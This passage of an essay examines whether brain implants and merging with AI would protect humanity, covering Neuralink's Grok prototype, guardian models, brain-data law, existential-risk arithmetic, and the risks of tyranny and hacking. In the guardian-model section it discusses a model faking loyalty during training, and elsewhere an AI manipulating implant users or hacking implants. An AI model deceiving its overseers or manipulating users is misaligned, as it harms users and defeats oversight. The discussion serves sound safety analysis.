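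Much of this is still a forecast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that present systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts and need a cooperative user and a lot of training. The loops already sold to consumers are modest, such as headbands that monitor a sleeper's brain waves and play sounds in response. A merger with AI would require a much closer connection, which would give the system more opportunities to influence its user.

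### Which choices are the patient's?

The Grok prototype that Neuralink tested in 2026 with a man who has ALS is a more immediate case. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes it as one of eight functions that the company's engineers built at his home in 72 hours. Suppose he wants to send flowers to his sister on Friday.

1. He decides to speak, but a model judges when he has made that decision.
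2. He silently says the instruction, and a decoder estimates the words. He chose the words, though the computer may receive different ones.
3. Grok works out how to carry out the instruction. He has chosen the present, the person and the day. Unless he says more, Grok chooses the florist, the flowers, the price and the message on the card.
4. Grok operates the computer. He can follow what happens on the screen, but he no longer makes each click.

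The second step could cause trouble, because another participant's speech decoder got 5.8% of words wrong. If errors are independent and equally likely for every word, a ten-word instruction has about a 55% chance (0.942¹⁰) of containing no errors. A human listener could often guess what he meant. Grok might too, but it might also buy the wrong thing. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink has tested faster ways to correct errors.

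The patient hands over the most choices in the third step, but this need not reduce his autonomy. An employer who asks an assistant to send flowers doesn't lose control of his life because the assistant picks the florist. The employer can find out what the assistant did, object to it, and give clearer instructions next time. The patient has some of this control, because he can see the screen. But when something goes wrong, he may have to rely on the same decoder that caused the problem, whereas an able-bodied user can grab the mouse. He would be safer if Grok had to show him the order and wait for his approval before paying.

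Grok's choices matter more when the task is to express something. Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to receive a Neuralink implant, has used Grok to suggest what to say in conversations and to draft some of his posts on X. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* raises the question of whether Smith or Musk's software is speaking. When Smith reads and approves a draft, he takes responsibility for it, as a politician does for a speech somebody else wrote. But if he often accepts a draft because it is good enough, other people may gradually come to know a version of him that Grok has partly written. The neurologist Eran Klein describes the problem as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

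Musk's companies make the implant, Grok and electric cars. A patient who asks Grok which electric car to buy therefore has reason to seek a second opinion, although the shared ownership does not mean that Grok favours Musk's companies.

But the benefits are large. During the same 72 hours the man telephoned his wife, using a synthetic voice that his implant controlled. Their relationship had begun on the telephone, and now they could joke on it again. In one of the videos he orders coffee in public. William Muirhead, the neurosurgeon who leads the British trial at UCLH, says in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* that the technology could "return autonomy to those with severe paralysis".

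He mainly means practical independence, but that also helps people govern their own lives. People who cannot communicate can't object to how their carers treat them or tell a doctor to stop, so even an imperfect decoder may give them much more control.

At a hearing of the Deutscher Ethikrat (2025), Germany's national ethics council, the researcher Frank Willett called user agency in communication implants "a solvable engineering problem". Engineers can reduce decoding errors and add a reliable way to stop the system. But someone still has to decide whether it should serve the user or the company when their interests differ.

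### Loyalty to the user, and the law

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the system should always serve the user. They would give it the duties of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, who must by law put a client's interests first because the client can't easily check the work. The system would owe its user loyalty, care and confidentiality. It would not be allowed, for example, to favour the company's profits or to share brain data without consent.

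They propose building in these duties by adding a second AI system, which they call a guardian model. The main model decodes brain activity and proposes an action, and the guardian checks the proposal against the rules and can block it. For the robotic arm, the guardian would let early brain activity make the arm more responsive but would block movement until the user consciously intended it. Experts such as doctors and lawyers would train the guardian by judging its decisions in simulated cases.

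Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that a model could learn to look loyal during training and behave differently afterwards, and that a company under financial pressure could change the rules. They therefore also want independent inspections and enforceable laws. Another weakness is that the guardian may depend on the same uncertain brain readings as the model it supervises. The guardian is also better suited to blocking a single bad action, such as sending data to an advertiser, than to catching a slow change in mood produced by thousands of harmless-looking adjustments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring to detect such drift.

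It is harder to say what loyalty requires once the device has changed what its user wants. The man with the anxiety implant may now sincerely prefer to ignore the bank. If the guardian follows his present wishes, it leaves the implant alone, and if it follows his earlier ones, it overrules him. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise that it is difficult to define a user's best interests without restricting his autonomy, and suggest letting users overrule the system. That protects him only as long as the implant has not distorted his judgement. He could instead agree in advance to have the implant switched off regularly so that he can review its effects. This would work for a device whose effects wear off quickly, but not for one that had permanently altered his brain.

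So far the law has dealt more with brain data than with devices that alter the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ruled for Guido Girardi, a former senator, against Emotiv, an American company whose headset had recorded his brain activity, and ordered the company to delete his data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that strict rules for all brain data could hinder research, since crude recordings may reveal little more than other personal information does. This is reasonable for present headsets, but a company that keeps the recordings could analyse them later with better software.

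In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a broader set of principles, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-therapeutic use by children, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation is not legally binding, so people manipulated by their implants would have to rely on national law, and could do so only if they realised what had happened.

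## 2020 to 2026: whether merging would reduce existential risk

Better laws could make implants safer for the people who have them. Elon Musk and Sam Altman hope for something larger, that joining people to AI will help humanity get through the arrival of machines more capable than itself. A device could be safe, legal and pleasant to use and still do nothing for that purpose. For merging to work as a defence, four conditions have to hold:

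1. **Timing.** The technology works, and enough people have it, before dangerous AI exists.
2. **Pace.** People joined to AI systems stay roughly as capable as AI systems with nobody attached.
3. **Control.** The human part of the joined system decides what the whole system does.
4. **Survival.** What comes out of the merger includes what people wanted to save.

Most objections to merging concern only one of three issues, which are pace, control and survival. Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits per second and de Garis's argument about the shrinking brain concern pace. The worry that implants could have objectives of their own concerns control. Schneider's doubt that chips can be conscious and Jonas's demand for "genuine" human life concern survival. An advocate who answered Schneider completely would still have to show that the technology will be ready in time.

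Since all four conditions have to hold, their probabilities multiply. The following numbers are invented and only show how the arithmetic works. Suppose the chance of meeting the timing condition is 0.1. If it is met, the chance of keeping pace is 0.3. If both hold, the chance of human control is 0.4, and if all three hold, the chance that the result counts as survival is 0.7. Then

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.0084

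or less than one in a hundred. Raising the chance of being ready in time from 0.1 to 0.5 gives 0.042, about one in 24. Settling every philosophical doubt about survival, so that 0.7 becomes 1, gives only 0.012.

Someone can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and guessing a low probability for each. The conditions are also connected. If implants did arrive in time, the most likely reason would be that AI had advanced slowly, which would also make keeping pace easier, so 0.3 might be too pessimistic.

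Merging would save humanity only in futures where it would otherwise have been lost, so the reduction in risk is the product multiplied by the chance of catastrophe without merging. If that chance is 20%, and merging is equally likely to succeed whether or not a catastrophe is coming, the reduction is 0.2 × 0.0084 = 0.00168, or about a sixth of a percentage point. The whole gain would disappear if the attempt itself caused a catastrophe in 0.21% of the futures that would otherwise have gone well.

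### AI's pace and the pace of implants

METR, an American research organisation, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system should complete half the time. METR tests systems on more than a hundred software tasks. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. That is at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon, about three years after GPT-4's release.

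METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction two months later lowered the scores of recent models by up to a fifth. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that they are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. These tests measure skill at software, and a system that can do two days of programming isn't necessarily dangerous, but they give some idea of how quickly the AI systems that humans would compete with are improving.

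Since 2024, Neuralink's best rate for cursor control has risen from eight bits per second to a little over ten. This rate and METR's measure of AI progress are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. But implants have been approaching ordinary human performance, while AI systems have exceeded what METR's tests can measure. The timing condition also requires a device that makes healthy people think far better, and no company has shown one in a patient.

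An advocate might reply that AI will speed up research on the brain as well. Yudkowsky expected something like this when he said that the airliner, once built, might upgrade the bird. The plan would then depend on a period in which AI is good enough to design the interface but not yet dangerous. Such a period might occur, but nobody knows how long it would last, and doctors testing the device on people would still have to wait for them to heal.

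### Ball's case for fusion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, describes a kind of merging that could arrive much sooner. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, he expects everyone to have an expert AI assistant, then the equivalent of a company with ten employees, then a hundred, then a thousand. His main fear is that events will become too fast and complicated for anyone to handle, not that AI will attack people. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up.

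Ball thinks this may not require surgery. Earbuds could carry sensors that record the brain's electrical activity through the skin. The recordings would be crude, but AI is good at finding meaning in crude signals. As an example, he mentions systems that detect respiratory disease from a single cough. He imagines a program that picks up the half-formed connections behind an essay someone wants to write, then researches and writes it in a few seconds.

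He also gives a reason why a joined system might outperform AI on its own. Much of what people know is tacit: they can use it but can't put it into words. A carpenter, for example, can feel when a joint is right but would struggle to explain how. AI systems with access to brain activity might draw on this knowledge. If so, the human part would contribute something that no unattached system had, whereas de Garis thought it would soon stop making any such contribution.

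But the advantage might not last, because a recording of the carpenter's brain at work is also training data. A model trained on recordings from enough carpenters would no longer need input from any of them. People who merged to stay useful could therefore end up supplying the data used to replace them.

The essay-writing program also creates a problem of control. Ball suggests that an AI system might express a user's desires better than the user can. She may be delighted with the essay, but she has no independent statement of her meaning to check it against. If the program slightly changed her argument, she might mistake the change for her own insight.

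Ball allows that the solution may be simpler, perhaps a breakthrough in user interface design. Writing, for example, changed how people think without any device in the head. A simpler solution would make timing much less of a problem. Better interfaces would help people cope with complexity, but they offer little protection against an AI system that its makers can't control.

### Kitamura's comparison of machines and grown tissue

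Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, considers how people might keep pace with AI if electronics alone aren't enough. A brain organoid is a small piece of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, at present mostly to study disease. Kitamura imagines attaching organoids to a person's brain to add capacity, and compares this with attaching a machine and with attaching both.

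Let Φ be the capacity of the natural brain. A machine adds some amount to it, and an organoid adds another. Kitamura assumes that engineers could make either addition as large as they liked. The comparison then depends on two further assumptions:

- The larger the organoid, the greater the risk to the user's identity.
- The user's own brain must do any thinking that directly decides whether she genuinely consents to something.

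The limit on machines follows from the second assumption. A machine can help with a decision only by exchanging information with the brain, and the brain can handle only as much information as its capacity, Φ, allows. Φ therefore limits the amount of genuine consent, however powerful the machine becomes. Organoids raise this limit because Kitamura counts them as part of the user's brain. If AI grows exponentially, people at first need no help, then can choose a machine or an organoid, and finally need organoids, with or without a machine. Kitamura favours using both, because the organoid can be smaller if a machine does some of the work.

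The risk to identity in the combined system would keep rising, although Kitamura describes it as "controlled". Suppose a machine can at most double what the biological tissue does without undermining consent, and AI starts level with one human brain and doubles every year. To keep up with AI, a person with a machine would need organoids equal to 15 extra brains after five years and 511 after ten. Without the machine, she would need 1,023 after ten years. The machine therefore roughly halves the extra tissue she needs, but that amount still about doubles each year. Few people would expect the original person to be recognisable after the addition of 511 brains' worth of tissue.

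The model's assumptions are open to doubt. Kitamura finds no risk to identity from machines because the model counts only the risk from organoids. Yet the epilepsy patient felt that surgeons had taken away a part of her when they removed a machine. The rule about consent may also be too strict, since patients genuinely consent to operations without working through the surgery themselves. If consent requires only an understanding of what is at stake, a machine could do far more before it undermined consent. Kitamura offers no data and acknowledges leaving out how quickly the technologies would develop, so the paper does not address the timing condition.

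### Enhancing people so that they can solve the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also want to make people more intelligent, but so that they can solve alignment, the problem of giving a superintelligent AI suitable goals. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website, they argue that today's researchers are unlikely to succeed on the first attempt that matters, but that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might. Such people could also design better treaties and institutions. If they sped up medicine and science, there would be less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI for its benefits.

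This plan requires the researchers to be clever enough to solve one problem, but nobody has to keep pace with AI forever. Everyone else can stay as they are, so the plan raises few doubts about whether humanity would survive the change. It also doesn't require joining a person to an AI system. The resources on the page mostly concern genetics, such as choosing or editing embryos. Brain-computer interfaces appear only in an article that speculates about how they might improve problem-solving.

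Controlling enhanced humans is a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", since they share basic motives and can usually follow each other's reasoning, and that people have some chance of telling who is really kind. Vinge was less comfortable with these shared motives. A researcher's values might also change as she became more intelligent, and the people who had chosen her for her kindness might not be able to follow her new reasons. But going one or two steps beyond Einstein is a much smaller change than matching a superintelligence, and other researchers could still check her work.

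A serious weakness of the plan is how long it would take. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a proposal to fund such work, points out that an enhanced child born today will not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. The proposal argues that if dangerous AI is 40 or 50 years away, getting enhanced researchers ten years sooner would still reduce the risk. That is true, but it doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives in ten years. Treating adults would be faster, but gene editing that makes an adult brain much more intelligent is also only a hope. Estimates of how well any of this would work are guesses, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* labels all the figures in its table as made up.

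Yudkowsky earlier argued that building a superhuman AI from scratch would probably be easier than upgrading a human to the same level, just as building an airliner is easier than enlarging a bird to that size. He can now favour human enhancement without contradicting himself, because he and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

### Whether the human part would stay in charge

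Some people hope that merging would itself make AI safe. Strad, a newcomer to the subject who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that making an AI system part of us would tie its aims to ours more firmly than programming could. Sharing a body doesn't do this by itself, since a tapeworm shares its host's body but has quite different interests. An AI system that would stop working when its user died might have a reason to keep her alive, but it would have no reason to let her decide anything, and a system that could copy itself elsewhere wouldn't need her to live.

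People can also lose control without an implant. In *AI as IA*, a chapter whose references suggest it was written around 2021, Erler and Müller (2025) discuss AI advisers that help people make decisions. They imagine a man called Theodore who lets an adviser invest his savings so that he can spend his time on other things, and they see nothing wrong with that. But if he also let it settle every serious moral question, and could justify his choices only by repeating its advice, they think he would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

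Such habits bear on existential risk because the power to overrule a machine is of little use to someone who has forgotten how to judge its advice. If Theodore's whole society relied on advisers for thirty years, it might keep every formal right to reject their advice but have nobody left who knew when to do so. Erler and Müller point to a better design, in which the adviser questions its user as Socrates did and leaves the conclusion to him. This would keep him in practice, but it would be slower, and a firm that made its managers answer such questions could lose business to one that didn't.

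Erler and Müller conclude that as AI surpasses people in one field after another, people will have more reason to seek a genuine fusion with machines. They are probably right that the wish to merge will grow. But it grows because machines are becoming better than their users at making judgments, which also makes it harder for users to keep judging for themselves.

### Why Torres says extinction and Altman says survival

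The survival condition depends on what one wants to preserve. People in this dispute have at least four things in mind, and the possible outcomes would affect them differently.

| Outcome | The biological species | The people now alive | Human values and capacities | Human authority over the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A merge under human control | Continues if people keep their bodies; ends if everyone moves to computers | Survive if a person can live through the change | Mostly kept, with some changed by choice | Kept, but perhaps only by those who merged |
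| A merge dominated by the machine part | May continue as living bodies | May live on without governing themselves | Kept only where they suit the machine part's goals | Lost |
| Unaltered humans with well-controlled AI | Continues | Survive, for an ordinary lifespan unless medicine extends it | Kept, though unused skills may fade | Kept by whoever controls the AI |

Altman wrote in 2017 that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants, and that without a successful merge they may "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres replies that the merge would also end the species. Torres quotes Altman as telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" is uploading our brains into the cloud, and that he would love it. In 2018 Altman signed up with the startup Nectome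 to have his brain digitised after his death. Torres argues that if everybody did this, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, just as if a superintelligence had killed everyone. Torres calls the view that posthumans should replace humanity "pro-extinctionist".

Torres is asking about the species, and Altman about people and their descendants. If everyone in a village moved to the same city, the village would end but the villagers would still be alive. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether one cares about the village or the villagers, and a person can reasonably care about both. Similarly, if uploading preserves people, Altman's outcome would end the species without anyone dying. If Schneider is right that uploading doesn't preserve people, they would die too, and the outcome would be extinction on anyone's view.

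Torres's case is weaker where it depends on interpreting what Altman means. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2026 that winning means people "crazy uplevel", and Torres takes this to mean that everyone becomes a mind on a computer. But Altman's idea of a merge also includes electrodes in the brain, and people with electrodes are still *Homo sapiens* and can have children. Torres also says Altman predicts that people who refuse to merge will be enslaved. But in the remark Torres quotes, Altman predicts that one side will enslave the other if there is no merge.

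What would happen to people who did not merge is still a good question, and Altman's essay does not explain how they would be protected. Torres expects most people to refuse to become software, and doubts that the billionaires who control superintelligence would offer the chance to the world's poor. This counts against extinction, because those left out would still be human. The species would end only if they died out, whether those who merged killed them or merely took the land and energy they needed.

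Merging could even make the worst outcomes worse. Torres points out that software doesn't age, so rulers who had also become software could torture a digital person forever. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* expresses unease about Altman's hope for "one team" of people and machines, and compares it to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. That objection would stand even if every human survived, because a team that nobody can leave may care about all its members and still give none of them authority over their own lives.

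Unaltered humans with well-controlled AI would keep most of what the table lists without having to resolve any puzzle about identity. Someone who wanted to live for a thousand years might still prefer to merge. But as protection against existential risk, merging appeals mainly to people who think efforts to control AI will fail, and they have to explain why efforts to control the machine part of a person would succeed.

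### Brain interfaces and permanent tyranny

Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces are an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The catastrophe in this case is totalitarian rule that never ends, which could destroy humanity's potential even if everyone lived. The argument has four steps:

1. Interfaces that read the brain could reveal disloyalty that people had carefully hidden, including disloyalty among the ruler's own officials.
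2. Interfaces that stimulate the brain could punish a rebellious thought as it occurred, or produce affection for the state and suppress anger at it.
3. A regime with both would be safe from revolts and coups, and nuclear weapons could protect it from invasion.
4. Democracies would still collapse from time to time, but these dictatorships would not, so over the centuries every country would become one.

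A simple model illustrates the last step. Suppose that each year a free country has a 0.5% chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 1% chance of becoming free. In the long run, 1/(0.5 + 1), or two-thirds, of countries are free. Now suppose that interfaces make it impossible for a dictatorship to become free. Even if every country starts out free, only 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, are still free after 200 years, and about 8% after 500. The numbers are again invented, but any constant yearly chance of becoming a dictatorship would eventually leave almost no countries free if dictatorships could never end.

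It is hard to believe that the chance of escape would be exactly zero, because dictators die, their heirs quarrel, and whoever maintains the implants has a great deal of power over the ruler. Present devices also need a cooperative user, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress, and a government that could force surgery on a whole population would already control it firmly. Still, a very small chance of escape would be almost as bad as none. At 0.05% a year, only about one country in eleven would be free in the long run.

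This danger grows as merging becomes more effective as a defence. A few dozen patients with implants for moving a cursor are no use to a tyrant. But protecting humanity from AI would presumably require a large part of the population to have capable implants, many of them able to stimulate the brain, and anyone who then seized power could use the implants already in place.

Rafferty considers several defences. Governments could ban non-medical interfaces, or campaigners could make them shameful, as they did with landmines. Keeping the technology from dictators would be difficult, because it requires no rare material like enriched uranium and companies intend to sell it to the public. Developers could instead satisfy consumers with non-invasive devices that mainly read the brain, similar to the earbuds Ball recommends. These devices would prevent control by stimulation but not surveillance,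 and Rafferty concedes that they might only increase demand for stronger ones.

### Hacking

Erler and Müller write that hackers could steal brain data from a brain interface, take over a machine the user controls, such as a robotic arm, or alter what the device sends into the brain. For a merger meant to protect people from AI, the last is the worst, because the attacker might be that AI. An AI system capable enough to threaten humanity would presumably be good at breaking into devices. It could also deceive people who have no brain interface, but only with words and images, and they could walk away from the screen.

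Rafferty hopes that friendly hackers, or an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics, could free people whose government controlled their implants. But an implant that nobody could break into would protect a dictator's control over its wearer as well as it protected her from criminals and hostile AI. A switch that only the wearer could operate would help against both dictators and outside attackers, as long as the implant had not altered her wish to use it.

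### When refusing becomes too expensive

Ball's greatest worry about merging is that people may be unable to opt out. He is deeply sceptical of regulation and regards the decision to merge as an individual right. But he expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and concludes that in the long run the state will have to protect people who refuse. Erler and Müller describe milder pressure that could arise much sooner. Soldiers have to obey orders, and an employer might require staff to wear headsets that measure their attention. Some Chinese schools have already tried such headsets on pupils.

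In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described how competition could lead people to hand over their skills to unconscious modules until they experienced nothing. The resulting systems could buy more hardware and make more copies of themselves than people who had kept their inner lives. Sotala and Yampolskiy later took up this worry.

The advantage need not be large. If one system in a million were unconscious, and the unconscious systems multiplied 10% faster each year than the conscious ones, the two groups would be equal in number after about 145 years. Bostrom argued that competition does not guarantee that the winners will be conscious or happy, or have anything else that people value, but he did not predict that they would lack these things.

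Chalmers's argument about Dave, whose experience stays when circuits replace his neurons, gives no assurance that someone who buys a faster planning module will stay conscious. Dave's circuits copy what each neuron did, and a company selling such a module has no reason to copy neurons. A better reply to him is that consciousness may be useful, so that minds without it would lose out to minds that have it. Nobody knows whether that is true of minds far more capable than ours.

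No individual can stop such a process by refusing, so Bostrom thought the remedy might have to be a world order with a single highest decision-maker, which he called a singleton. It could tax or restrain the faster competitors. A singleton might be a democratic federation, but it would need enough power to keep anyone anywhere from escaping its rules. When brain interfaces are common, people should be afraid of giving anyone that much power, for the reasons Rafferty gives. Yet without some restraint, a merger that began under human control might not remain under it.

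### Slowing the machines down

Slower AI development would change most of these calculations, and there were prominent calls for it in 2026. Torres called in Truthdig for boycotts and protests to stop the race to superintelligence. In September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a more moderate proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman and Musk, the two best-known advocates of merging, had endorsed, at least in words, a different way of dealing with the same danger.

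Slowing AI development is partly an alternative to merging with machines. It adapts machines to people by holding AI back until people can control it, an option Günther Anders thought his contemporaries had stopped considering. These newer agreements would restrain those who build AI, whereas the treaty Annas and colleagues wanted would restrain those who alter human beings. If the agreements led to well-controlled AI, nobody would need an implant for protection.

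Slowing AI could also help enhancement by buying time. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal depends on that time, because the researchers it relies on may not have been born yet. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance of being ready in time from 0.1 to 0.5 made merging five times as likely to succeed. But if slowing AI also halves the chance of catastrophe without merging, from 20% to 10%, it removes ten percentage points of risk by itself, and merging removes a further 0.1 × 0.042, or about 0.4 of a point. On these invented numbers, someone who wanted merging to succeed would do best to campaign for slower AI, which would provide most of the reduction in risk even if the implants never worked.

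The length of the delay matters as well. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. This shows that companies can stop, so Vinge's claim that competition makes restraint impossible is too strong. But two weeks is far too short to help a programme that needs 20 to 25 years for a child to grow up. Even a pause of a few years might be long enough to improve the control of AI but not long enough for enhancement.

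Ball published the main objection in Hyperdimensional two years before these proposals. He argues that firm limits on AI would require governments to police the distribution of software worldwide, by force if necessary, with surveillance on an unprecedented scale. His objection is strongest against a permanent ban on every powerful program. It is weaker against an agreement among the few companies that can afford the largest data centres, though such an agreement would do less to stop smaller developers later.

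Merging would still require government regulation and international coordination. Ball wants the state to protect people who refuse to merge, Rafferty wants international norms on what interfaces may do, and Bostrom's remedy for competition would go further than any AI treaty that governments discussed in 2026. Governments that could enforce all of this could probably also slow AI development, and they could start before there were implants to regulate.
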